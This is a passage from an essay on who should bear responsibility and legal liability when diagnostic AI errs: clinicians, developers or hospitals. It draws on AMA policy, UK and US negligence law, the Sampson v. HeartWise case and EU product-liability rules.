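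Durán and Jongsma add that physicians already use machines they cannot fully explain, such as MRI scanners, and are still responsible for how they use them. So not understanding a mechanism does not by itself remove responsibility, which defeats the version of the gap argument that relies only on opacity. However, clinicians may be less able to detect a faulty result from diagnostic AI than a faulty MRI image. A radiologist can learn what common imaging faults look like, but when the software flags nothing, the result looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

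A reliable result also does not determine what a physician should do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could believe the prediction, and both would be trying to keep the baby safe.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object that Durán and Jongsma say in one place that reliabilism does not require transparency, and in another that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. They also suggest that clinicians who can retrace a recommendation may be less likely to trust it too much, though only experiments can settle this. Their most important objection is that an algorithm that is reliable in one place and time may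 not be reliable in another. They imagine one that learns to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer. If the factory closes, the algorithm may go on overestimating the danger, and patients may have unnecessary surgery. By contrast, aspirin's mechanism did not change during the years when doctors used it without knowing how it worked.

The unfamiliar scanner is a problem of this kind. A full account of the detector's weights would not have helped the radiologist, but a list of the scanners on which the developer had tested it would have. Proposals for giving patients more information also focus on the AI's development, testing and use. Sand and colleagues discuss work by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. To do so, patients would need to know what data the developer used, how people labelled them, how well the AI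 performed in tests, and how staff and software divided the work. A clinician could provide all of this without understanding the network's inner workings.

Reliability is not enough when the software makes a value judgement. Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy without revealing whether it prioritises a longer life over less pain. The patient cannot learn from accuracy tests whether that priority matches their own. A bleed detector is easier to assess, because a scan either shows a bleed or does not, and the developer can disclose how it weighed misses against false alarms when it set the threshold.

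The better view, then, is that clinicians must know how reliable a diagnostic tool is and in what conditions, but don't need to know how it works.

### Responsibility before the error

Sand and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on blame, liability and accountability, all of which arise after harm has occurred. They emphasize forward-looking responsibility instead. They argue that even a well-designed system can fail when its users lack skill, so physicians need to be competent to judge its output, which includes knowing the system's limits and their own. This competence matters most when a physician can neither confirm nor refute the output.

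Sand and colleagues also criticise answers to the gap that stop at a general duty to be answerable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) argues that responsibility for AI must stay with the humans who develop and use it. Sand and colleagues read him as expecting both groups to fill the gaps in their knowledge so that they can answer for it. They object that this is too vague, because even a bad answer would meet such a duty, and they want to specify what a physician must know to give a good one.

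This approach can reduce the number of deaths that nobody could have foreseen, though it cannot identify anyone to blame for them and is not meant to. It also changes who deserves blame for later deaths. Suppose that after the first missed bleed, the hospital makes a named person responsible for testing the detector whenever a scanner changes. If that person skips the test and the detector misses another bleed, the ignorance is now culpable, so the second premise of the gap argument no longer holds, although the first still does.

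The difficulty is choosing the right person to hold responsible. Sand and colleagues want clinicians to monitor AI systems' accuracy over time and watch for signs of tampering. But *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* warns against requiring physicians to review AI output in ways that are beyond their abilities. A radiologist can report a suspicious result, but the hospital has to collect enough results to reveal a pattern, and only the developer can retrain the detector.

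## The view that developers and hospitals should carry the liability

Developers and hospitals can correct faults in software that detects bleeds, while a radiologist can only report them. Supporters of this view conclude that patients harmed by diagnostic AI should get compensation from the companies that design and sell it and the hospitals that choose it and require staff to use it. This view concerns liability, so clinicians would still be accountable. For example, a radiologist might still have to explain a missed bleed to the patient's family while the developer's insurer pays the family compensation.

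### The case for moving the cost

Developers choose the training data, set the threshold, issue updates and decide how widely to test the software. Hospitals choose the product, connect it to their scanners and decide how many scans each radiologist must read. In an interview with TechNation, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA) called it misguided to put all the liability for a faulty output on the end user. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the AMA's standing policy, which gives the general principle that liability should be assigned so that whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm has a reason to do so.

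Suppose 500 hospitals use the bleed detector, and each scans 2,000 patients a year, of whom 100 have a bleed. At 90% sensitivity, the software would miss 5,000 bleeds a year in total. An update that raised sensitivity to 95% would halve that number by improving detection at every hospital at once, which no individual radiologist could do. The number of patients saved would be much smaller than 2,500, because radiologists catch many of the software's misses.

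If the developer never pays for a missed bleed, its main financial reason to make the update is to sell more licences. That incentive may be weak, because buyers often cannot tell a good product from a poor one. Regulatory clearance is little help, since all three systems in the Stockholm comparison had it and still differed widely. Contracts can also protect a developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

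Supporters also argue that a company can insure against errors and spread the cost across its customers through the price. This is a weaker reason to move liability, because doctors' insurance already spreads the cost, and taxpayers ultimately pay for negligence in the NHS. However, a radiologist's insurance doesn't give the developer a reason to find more bleeds.

### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

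The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United Kingdom. The society, a member-owned organisation that helps doctors and dentists with negligence claims and disciplinary inquiries, says that a doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting a sound recommendation if the patient then comes to harm, or for following a bad one. In the second case, the doctor risks becoming a liability sink for software they may barely understand. The society adds that existing product liability law does not readily cover software, which makes the developer harder to sue than the doctor.

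Two invented cases illustrate the risk. In one, a 69-year-old woman taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP's practice enters her blood tests into an AI system, which wrongly recommends a higher dose. The GP follows the recommendation, and a week later she needs surgery and intensive care for a bleed in her gut. The Medical Protection Society concludes that the GP remains clinically responsible for the prescription but that the developer should also be liable.

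The other case concerns a diagnosis. A 64-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months, and his GP refers him for a chest X-ray. The software highlights nothing. Reassured, the radiologist attributes a prominent area near the right lung root to the shape of the aorta. The GP treats the man for reflux. Six months later, scans show lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months. A second look at the original X-ray reveals an abnormality that should have led to further tests. Here too, the society would make both the radiologist and the developer liable.

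The society is therefore asking for shared liability. It objects to a clinician paying for everything, but does not suggest in either case that the clinician should pay nothing. The warfarin case also supports the argument less than it first appears to. The society mentions that the practice entered blood tests into the software, but not that anyone entered the vomiting and diarrhoea, which can change how strongly warfarin acts. If the GP knew about the illness and nobody had entered it, the GP was better placed to catch the error.

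The society wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that liability is shared. A patient would then have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the developer was careless. The society expects that doctors would adopt AI faster as a result, developers would make it safer, and the NHS and privately insured clinicians would pay less for claims. It says that placing liability on those in control has raised safety standards in aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices. However, regulators in those industries also test or certify products before sale, so liability is unlikely to be the only cause.

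The society has an interest in the outcome because its members would pay less. It also has no count of clinicians who have already become liability sinks. Negligence claims take years to arise, and the paper presents the danger as a risk under current law. Such a count is needed to show that clinicians are already paying for developers' faults, but not to support the argument about incentives.

A 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin, also objects to what people expect of physicians. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) quotes co-author Shefali Patil, a management researcher, as saying physicians must "flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain". Her co-author Christopher Myers compares this to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying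 it. They warn that the pressure could lead to burnout and more medical errors. They want hospitals to provide training and feedback on when to trust the software, and lawmakers to clarify who is responsible when it contributes to harm.

"Flawlessly" overstates the demand if it refers to negligence law, which requires competent care. Physicians may still feel they have to be flawless, because an error that was hard to see at the time can look obvious once everyone knows the diagnosis. Patil and Myers's complaint is fairer if nobody has told a radiologist how often the software fails on scans like the one she is reading.

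### When the AMA would shield physicians

The AMA goes further than the British society. In late October 2026, it released an issue brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's reasoning that physicians have too little control over how these tools are developed and deployed to be expected to protect patients from every fault.

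On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of lobbying for new laws. Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describe the situations in which physicians would have protection:

- The physician used an AI product as intended, and the product injured the patient.
- The clinical AI product was defective. The vendor, manufacturer or distributor would then be liable.
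- The physician chose not to use an AI tool or declined to follow its recommendation.
- A hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor required the use of a particular product, and this led to a harmful error. Whoever imposed the requirement would be responsible.

The AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A patient might win a case against a small company that cannot pay without insurance.

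Standing policy, as Tyroch reprints it, is that physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance when they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. If a company uses a non-disclosure agreement to hide flaws or patient harm, the company should be liable for any harm that results.

Of the three missed bleeds, the one on the unfamiliar scanner best meets these conditions for the shield. The radiologist had no reason to know that the detector had become less sensitive, while the developer and the hospital had, between them, the information needed to warn her. The visible bleed meets the conditions least well, because the radiologist's failure to read the scan properly is not part of the technology's performance. If the manufacturer's instructions tell radiologists to read every scan in full, a radiologist who skimmed it also did not use the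 product as intended.

In the case of the faint bleed, the family may receive nothing from anyone. The radiologist took proper care, and the detector finds 90% of bleeds, as its developer promised, so missing one of the other 10% does not clearly make it defective. Strict liability for defects makes developers pay only when a product is worse than people are entitled to expect.

The phrase "as intended" could also let developers avoid liability, because they write the instructions. A company could tell users never to rely on the absence of a flag while advertising how much time the detector saves. Any radiologist who saved time by relying on the absence of a flag would then lose the law's protection. Such a law would work only if courts considered how the developer expected people to use the product in practice as well as what its manual said.

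Protecting physicians who reject AI is harder to justify as a permanent rule. It removes half of the bind that the British society describes, but it conflicts with the duty, which Omeljančiuk and colleagues defend, to consult a tool that good evidence supports. An older AMA policy justifies the protection on narrower grounds, stating that physicians should not face penalties for avoiding AI while regulation, validation and standards of care are "in flux". On that reasoning, the protection should lapse for a particular tool once the evidence for it is good.

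Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because opaque software makes flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The hospitals' argument is not fully convincing, because a hospital can compare the detector's flags with its radiologists' final reports without knowing how the detector works. A developer cannot easily do this without the hospital's records.

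### When the maker answers for an autonomous system

The case for moving liability is strongest when no clinician reviews the result. The AMA's standing policy is that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment are in the best position to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, and "must accept this liability" through insurance and in their agreements with users. Including misdiagnosis means that developers are also liable for a wrong result from a product that works exactly as they said it would.

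This policy concerns products like the diabetic eye-screening system first sold as IDx-DR. A clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software alone decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist. The clinic can still make mistakes, such as screening a patient for whom the system is unsuitable or failing to act on a positive result. But if the photographs are good and the software wrongly clears the patient, nobody at the clinic has made the diagnosis.

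A maker that accepts liability for such errors can estimate their cost in advance. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, *Se* the sensitivity, *q* the share of missed patients who receive compensation and *D* the average payment, then

$$\text{expected cost per test} = p\,(1-Se)\,q\,D$$

Suppose that 20% of patients have the disease, one missed patient in 50 receives compensation, and the average payment is $100,000. Liability would then cost the maker about $51 per test at the 87.2% sensitivity measured in the trial of 900 patients, and $20 at 95% sensitivity. The maker would therefore have a reason to spend up to $31 per test on that improvement, and it could include the remaining liability cost in its price. Apart from the trial figures, these numbers are invented, but an insurer would have to make the same kind of calculation.

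The calculation counts missed disease but not false alarms, for which patients seldom win compensation. A maker in this position could cut its costs by lowering the threshold and sending more healthy people to specialists, while patients and health systems paid for the extra appointments. So maker liability needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms, which a regulator or purchaser could set.

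Some American proposals would let AI make treatment decisions as well. Tyroch, in a resolution to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice, lists three:

- Utah is running a pilot project in which the technology company Doctronic may use AI to renew prescriptions independently.
- The Cicero Institute, a policy organisation in Texas, has written a model bill for an autonomous AI provider.
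- The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, explores whether AI approved by the FDA could prescribe drugs.

Renewing a prescription is a more limited task than diagnosing a new illness, since a doctor has usually made the diagnosis already. But the patient's condition may have changed, and software that renews the drug without detecting the change has in effect confirmed an outdated diagnosis. Tyroch's resolution asked the AMA to write model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against licensing AI "providers".

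The AMA's delegates took a similar position in June 2026. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing or care management must be part of a physician-led team and operate "at the direction of the treating physician". They must also have transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy, preserve continuity of care and comply with relevant regulations, including those on liability. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) summarises the principle as AI being an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In November, the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* also set out its opposition to licensing AI.

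These policies are hard to combine. Under the standing policy, a few exceptions may operate without a physician able to intervene, and their makers should accept liability. The June policy requires a physician's direction. In October, between the two sets of policies its delegates adopted, the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Under the framework, authority and oversight can change as the evidence changes, and accountability should depend on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

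One way to reconcile them is to read "direction" as deciding when to use the tool. A physician who sends a diabetic patient for automated eye screening directs its use without checking the photographs. On this reading, the physician is responsible for choosing the test and following up the result, and the maker for a wrong result. If "direction" requires the physician to review every result, the system is no longer autonomous and loses most of its main benefit, which is screening patients where specialists are scarce.

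### Can physicians claim authority and decline liability?

In June, the AMA asked for physicians to direct diagnostic AI, and in November it asked for laws to protect them when the AI is wrong. A critic could object that a profession that claims authority over a tool should also accept responsibility for its results, since people who insist on making the final decision usually answer for it. A speaker on an AMA panel similarly said physicians should understand that "they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*.

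The best reply is that directing the use of a tool differs from controlling how it is made. A surgeon decides where to cut, but if a scalpel blade snaps because of a flaw in the steel, the manufacturer should pay. The Medical Protection Society uses this comparison when it asks for the same clarity about AI that doctors have about defective physical equipment. The speaker on the AMA panel also demanded mandatory transparency from developers, so that physicians would know what the tools can and cannot do.

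However, a detector gives advice, and a radiologist can look at the scan and disagree with that advice, whereas a surgeon cannot inspect a scalpel's steel during an operation. The authority the AMA wants for physicians is largely the authority to disagree, and it would mean little if they had no duty to use it well. The objection therefore holds for the visible bleed, which the radiologist could have found by looking at the scan herself, but not for the unfamiliar scanner if she could not have known from her screen that the detector had become unreliable.

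The same distinction applies when use is required. A hospital that makes radiologists run every scan through the detector may still let them reject its results. Under the standing AMA policy, all liability transfers to whoever imposed the requirement only if the requirement "prevents mitigation of risk and harm". This is better than shielding physicians whenever use is compulsory. The rule would cover a hospital that gave radiologists no time to read unflagged scans, for example. It would cover fewer cases in California. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that a new law there requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI.

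### Whether a shield would weaken checking

The practical argument for holding clinicians responsible was that having to justify a diagnosis gives them a reason to look for errors. A radiologist who knows that the developer will pay may read unflagged scans less carefully. The promise of faster adoption makes this worry more serious. The AMA's *White House AI Action Plan* says liability concerns make physicians hesitate to adopt AI, and some of that hesitation may be what keeps them checking.

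Physicians have other reasons to check. They care about their patients, and a medical board can discipline them no matter who pays the compensation. Experiments are needed to measure how much the threat of being held responsible improves diagnosis, and the effect may vary with the clinician and the kind of threat. But a law that removed all liability from physicians would remove one reason for care, including in cases where a careful reading could save a life.

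A simple split of liability would weaken each party's reason to take care. Suppose that retesting the detector after a scanner update costs £60,000 and would prevent £100,000 in compensation. A developer that had to pay all the compensation would retest, but one that had to pay half would save only £50,000 by retesting, so it would have no financial reason to do so.

A better arrangement would make the radiologist liable only if she reads the scan carelessly, and the developer liable for defects whether or not it was careless. A careful reading would fully protect her from liability, which would give her a strong reason to read carefully. The developer would still pay when a defect harmed a patient despite her care. If both were at fault, as in the case of the delayed cancer diagnosis, a court could make both contribute to the damages. The hospital would be liable for its own failures, such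 as setting an impossible workload or never testing the detector on its own scanner.

This arrangement addresses most of the concern behind the liability-sink argument, because the radiologist is no longer liable for faults she could not have found. It protects her less than the AMA's policy would if interpreted most broadly, since any use "as intended" might then be enough to shield her from liability. It also depends on a court judging her reading of the scan fairly after the event. Once the patient has died and everyone knows where the bleed was, the court could easily mistake a faint bleed for an obvious one.

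## Whom the law holds liable now

Current law is closest to the clinician-centred view. In the United States, physicians are liable for malpractice whether or not they used AI (AJMC, 2026). Patients there and in the UK find it harder to sue a software company than a doctor or a hospital. The European Union is about to make it easier to bring claims against developers.

### What a patient has to prove

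To win an American malpractice claim, the patient, or the family if the patient has died, must show that four things are more likely than not true: the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, the clinician breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the breach caused an injury, and the injury did harm. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the circumstances.

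In the stroke case, duty and harm are easy to show. A radiologist owes a duty to a patient whose scan she reports, even if they never meet, and the patient's death is the harm. The dispute would be about breach, and other radiologists would testify about what a competent reader would have seen. A wrong report is not in itself a breach, so the family should be able to prove breach for the visible bleed but not for the faint one.

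A claim can fail on causation even when the radiologist was careless. The family has to show that a careful reading would have found the bleed, that the team would then have withheld the drug, and that the patient would probably have lived. If only 40% of patients with such a bleed survive even with a correct diagnosis, the patient would probably have died anyway, and in many states the family would lose. Some states would instead compensate them for the lost chance of survival.

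A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, though, and a hospital's liability for them may depend on whether it presented them to patients as its own staff. Patients can also sue a hospital for its own negligence, such as choosing equipment carelessly, but courts have been cautious about this. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants that the treating doctor had selected, but it left open whether the hospital might have been negligent in not investigating the implants. A family could make a similar argument about a hospital's choice of bleed detector.

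### Following the AI or rejecting it

The Medical Protection Society describes a bind in which doctors risk a claim if they reject good AI advice or follow bad advice. Whether doctors face this bind depends on how the advice compares with the standard of care. Suppose a scan shows a lung nodule of a size and shape that competent specialists would normally biopsy. The AI recommends either the standard biopsy or another scan in a few months, which is unusual. If the nodule is cancer, the biopsy is the right choice. If it is harmless, waiting is better, because the biopsy needle can collapse a lung.

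The table assumes that each wrong choice harms the patient. Its last column shows what would happen if courts required doctors to follow the AI.

| AI's advice | Right or wrong | Doctor's response | Result | Doctor exposed now? | Exposed if courts required following the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (standard) | Right | Follows | Biopsy finds the cancer early | No | No |
| Biopsy (standard) | Right | Rejects | Cancer spreads | **Yes** | **Yes** |
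| Biopsy (standard) | Wrong | Follows | Needless biopsy collapses a lung | No | No |
| Biopsy (standard) | Wrong | Rejects | Patient avoids a needless biopsy | No | No |
| Wait (unusual) | Right | Follows | Patient avoids a needless biopsy | No | No |
| Wait (unusual) | Right | Rejects | Needless biopsy collapses a lung | Usually no | **Yes** |
| Wait (unusual) | Wrong | Follows | Cancer spreads | **Yes** | No |
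| Wait (unusual) | Wrong | Rejects | Biopsy finds the cancer early | No | No |

At present, a doctor who orders the biopsy is fairly safe from liability whatever the AI recommended, while a doctor who waits risks liability if the cancer spreads. Doctors can therefore usually protect themselves by giving standard care. The law thus gives them a reason to treat AI as confirmation of what they would have done anyway, which harms patients for whom the unusual advice was better.

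A jury might not apply the rule this neatly. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

The standard of care can change as more doctors use a tool. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, expects this to happen gradually and in some subspecialties before others, according to Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026). He says failing to use AI is not a breach until enough doctors in the field use it.

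The last column of the table is an extreme, and courts could stop well short of it. Many states protect a doctor who follows an approach that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. If following the AI became one such approach, a doctor could defend either following its advice to wait or ordering the standard biopsy against that advice. The only doctor in the table still exposed to liability would be the one who waited after the AI recommended the standard biopsy. The bind would therefore be weakest while the profession was still divided about the tool.

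A duty to use AI would also differ from a duty to obey it. The software might advise waiting when an old scan it never received shows that the nodule has grown. A doctor who rejects the advice for that reason has used the tool properly. A court that treated every rejection as a breach would remove the main reason for having a doctor review the advice.

The table fits image reading less well than it fits advice about what to do. The standard of care governs how carefully a radiologist reads a scan, but it doesn't determine whether that scan shows a bleed. She risks liability if she rejects a correct flag and a competent reader would have seen the bleed on a second look. She also risks liability if she accepts a false flag that a competent reader would have recognised as an artefact. She can't avoid liability by choosing a conventional option, so she has to rely on reading the scan well.

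The software's output may also become evidence against the radiologist, because the family's lawyers can show that she had a warning and dismissed it. In the stroke example, about half of all flags are wrong, so dismissing one proves little on its own. In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), health care lawyer Dan Silverboard advises physicians to record whether they used AI, whether they followed it and why, and mentions North Carolina as a state with guidance on such records. A note of what the radiologist saw when she dismissed the flag would help a court judge her decision as it looked at the time.

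### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

The Alabama wrongful death case that Bettelheim cites is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The state's Supreme Court decided it in May 2023, and the legal website Justia has published the decision.

Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors owned the clinic, which had licensed a heart-screening programme from HeartWise.

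Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters in Texas. HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software, which compared the results with set protocols and produced a report marking each one "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. The company received measurements from the ultrasound of Sampson's heart but apparently not the images, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died.

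The report listed the ultrasound measurements as normal. The same doctor had read Sampson's electrocardiogram as normal, though a cardiologist later testified that it was too poor in quality to interpret. In September, according to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner found him healthy. He collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy attributed his death to an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

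Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors for negligence, and HeartWise and the clinic for fraud as well. The trial court granted all the defendants summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld HeartWise's win on negligence for several reasons:

- The licensing agreement left final decisions about patient care to the clinic. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in its software, and the widow had not alleged that it failed at either.
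- She had no evidence of such a failure. Her own cardiologist said that the programme suited people in their fifties, that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it, and that he was not criticising HeartWise.
- She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint had not alleged this and her experts had not said it.
- The negligence she did allege concerned medical care. Alabama's Medical Liability Act governs such claims, and she had conceded that the Act did not apply to HeartWise.

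The licensing agreement was therefore only one reason HeartWise won on negligence. The court revived the fraud claim against the company, however, because a jury could find that statements on its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The fraud claim against the clinic failed because he saw the sign and brochure there only after arriving for his appointment.

The Supreme Court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, but on procedural grounds. These defendants had never asked for summary judgment on those claims, so the trial court should not have granted it. The Supreme Court said that interpreting scans and diagnosing heart problems was the doctors' job, but it did not decide whether they had done it negligently.

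HeartWise's software was probably not AI in today's sense. The opinion describes protocols that a doctor had developed, and nothing in it suggests that the software learned from data, although the widow's complaint said that the company advertised "proprietary algorithms" drawing on decades of data. The software also handled measurements, whereas a bleed detector checks the scan itself for bleeding, as the radiologist does. Its developer would find it harder to argue that interpretation was entirely someone else's job.

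The decision therefore protects developers less than it may seem to. The court accepted that a serious mistake in a HeartWise report could foreseeably injure a patient. A family suing over a missed bleed could allege, as Sampson's widow did not, that the developer chose a poor threshold or trained the software on too few types of scanner, and could call an expert to support the allegation.

The family would need the developer's records to prove this, and two American rulings in 2026 concerned access to such records. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When medical AI reaches court* reports that in September a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from the company Acclarent over redacted documents about TruDi, its navigation system for sinus surgery. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and one alleges that the system misled her surgeon about where his instruments were. Acclarent's owner says no evidence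 links the AI to the injuries. In March, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm it allegedly used to end coverage for patients' care. Neither ruling concerned a diagnosis or decided who was liable.

### Sign-off rules and vendor contracts

Silverboard told Shryock that several American states, through statutes or medical boards, make a medical professional ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting an AI recommendation. Clinicians in Texas who use AI to record patient encounters must also verify the record. Silverboard concludes that an AI program would not be solely responsible for a patient's injury, because the clinician has to sign off on its recommendations.

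A signature establishes who made the decision, but the patient still has to show that this person breached the standard of care. The patient can normally sue the developer as well.

Vendors use contracts to limit that second risk. Silverboard says many contracts require a physician's sign-off and broadly disclaim liability, though a vendor might still be liable for a wholly deficient program, such as one trained on false data. A disclaimer can prevent the hospital that agreed to it from recovering its losses from the vendor, but it does not ordinarily bar a claim by the patient, who did not agree to it. The contract in *Sampson* also divided the work between HeartWise and the clinic, and that division helped determine which mistakes HeartWise had to answer for.

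Contracts can also move liability towards the developer. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening system IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes.

A patient who sues a developer can try to prove negligence or can claim that the product was defective. A defect claim relies on strict liability, which American courts have hesitated to apply to health software. They have tended to treat such software as a service that supports a doctor's decision. Developers also benefit from the learned intermediary doctrine. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, explains in Physicians Practice that a device maker can typically meet its duty to warn by informing the physician, who then has to interpret the information for the patient.

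In the case of the unfamiliar scanner, the developer could argue under this doctrine that it had done its duty if it had warned in its documentation that the detector was unreliable on other scanners. If it knew about the problem and left it out, the doctrine would not protect it, because nobody had informed the physician.

FDA clearance protects few AI developers from state-law claims. Most of their devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to bring state-law claims over a device cleared this way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked such claims over a device that had passed the FDA's stricter premarket approval. Simon expects many claims against makers of 510(k) devices.

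Martin Hilbert, who studies digital information at the University of California, Davis, went further, telling Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But he was speaking about AI in general, and a developer of diagnostic AI can usually point to a doctor who reviewed the result.

### Human oversight and product liability in the European Union

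The EU has separate laws on AI safety and on compensation for harm. Its AI Act, a safety law, treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

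Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028.

The Act does not decide who compensates a patient, but it may influence the answer. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that making a physician a supervisor also implies a share of responsibility when something goes wrong. They imagine a clinic that installs a fast, accurate system for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. Physicians no longer fully assess patients and only review the system's output, so the clinic gives each of them more patients. With little time per case, most would probably accept whatever the system recommended. They would then become "liability sponges", also called liability sinks, for a workflow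 the clinic had designed.

Giorgetti and colleagues also point out that Article 14 gives little detail about how oversight should work in practice. Even so, once the Act's duties apply, a physician in that clinic could use it in her defence by arguing that the clinic made her the supervisor without the support the law requires.

The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, so developers are strictly liable for its defects. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

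The directive also prevents a developer from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a disclaimer of the American kind would not defeat the patient's claim. If a defect and a clinician's mistake both contribute to the harm, the mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, but the developer may then seek a contribution from the clinician or hospital. If a radiologist misses a visible bleed and the detector is defective, the family can therefore recover the full amount from the developer without first settling how the developer, radiologist and hospital should share it.

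The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market, so patients at the same hospital may have different rights depending on when its software went on sale. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and patients will sue under their own country's legislation.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. National law therefore still governs negligence claims against clinicians and hospitals, and the EU's main change to liability concerns developers.

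### Negligence and software in the United Kingdom

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts the EU's approach with the UK's, which relies on older law. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product mainly as "goods", which lawyers have usually taken to mean physical things. In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) says courts have held that software is not a product under the Act, but that the position is not entirely settled.

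Radiology equipment with embedded AI might count as a product, while a chatbot probably would not, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). A family's rights could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought its bleed detector as part of a CT scanner or as a separate program, even if both versions made the same error. The Law Commission is reviewing these rules, and Bevan Brittan (2026) expected a public consultation in the second half of 2026.

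Patients harmed by standalone software have to rely mainly on negligence. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how English law applies to harm from AI. The statement does not bind the courts, but judges may find it persuasive. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce concluded that established principles are sufficient.

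The central principle for clinicians is the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. The later *Bolitho* case added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

Doctors can face the same bind under this test as in the United States. A clinician who doesn't understand a tool, or who fails to check its output properly, may be found negligent. But the drafters also give the example of a radiologist who fails to use an AI system that is very effective at identifying tumours. They say the question is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism should have used AI" (quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*). *Bolam* eases the bind while responsible radiologists disagree about a tool, since both those who use it and those who don't may have respectable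 support.

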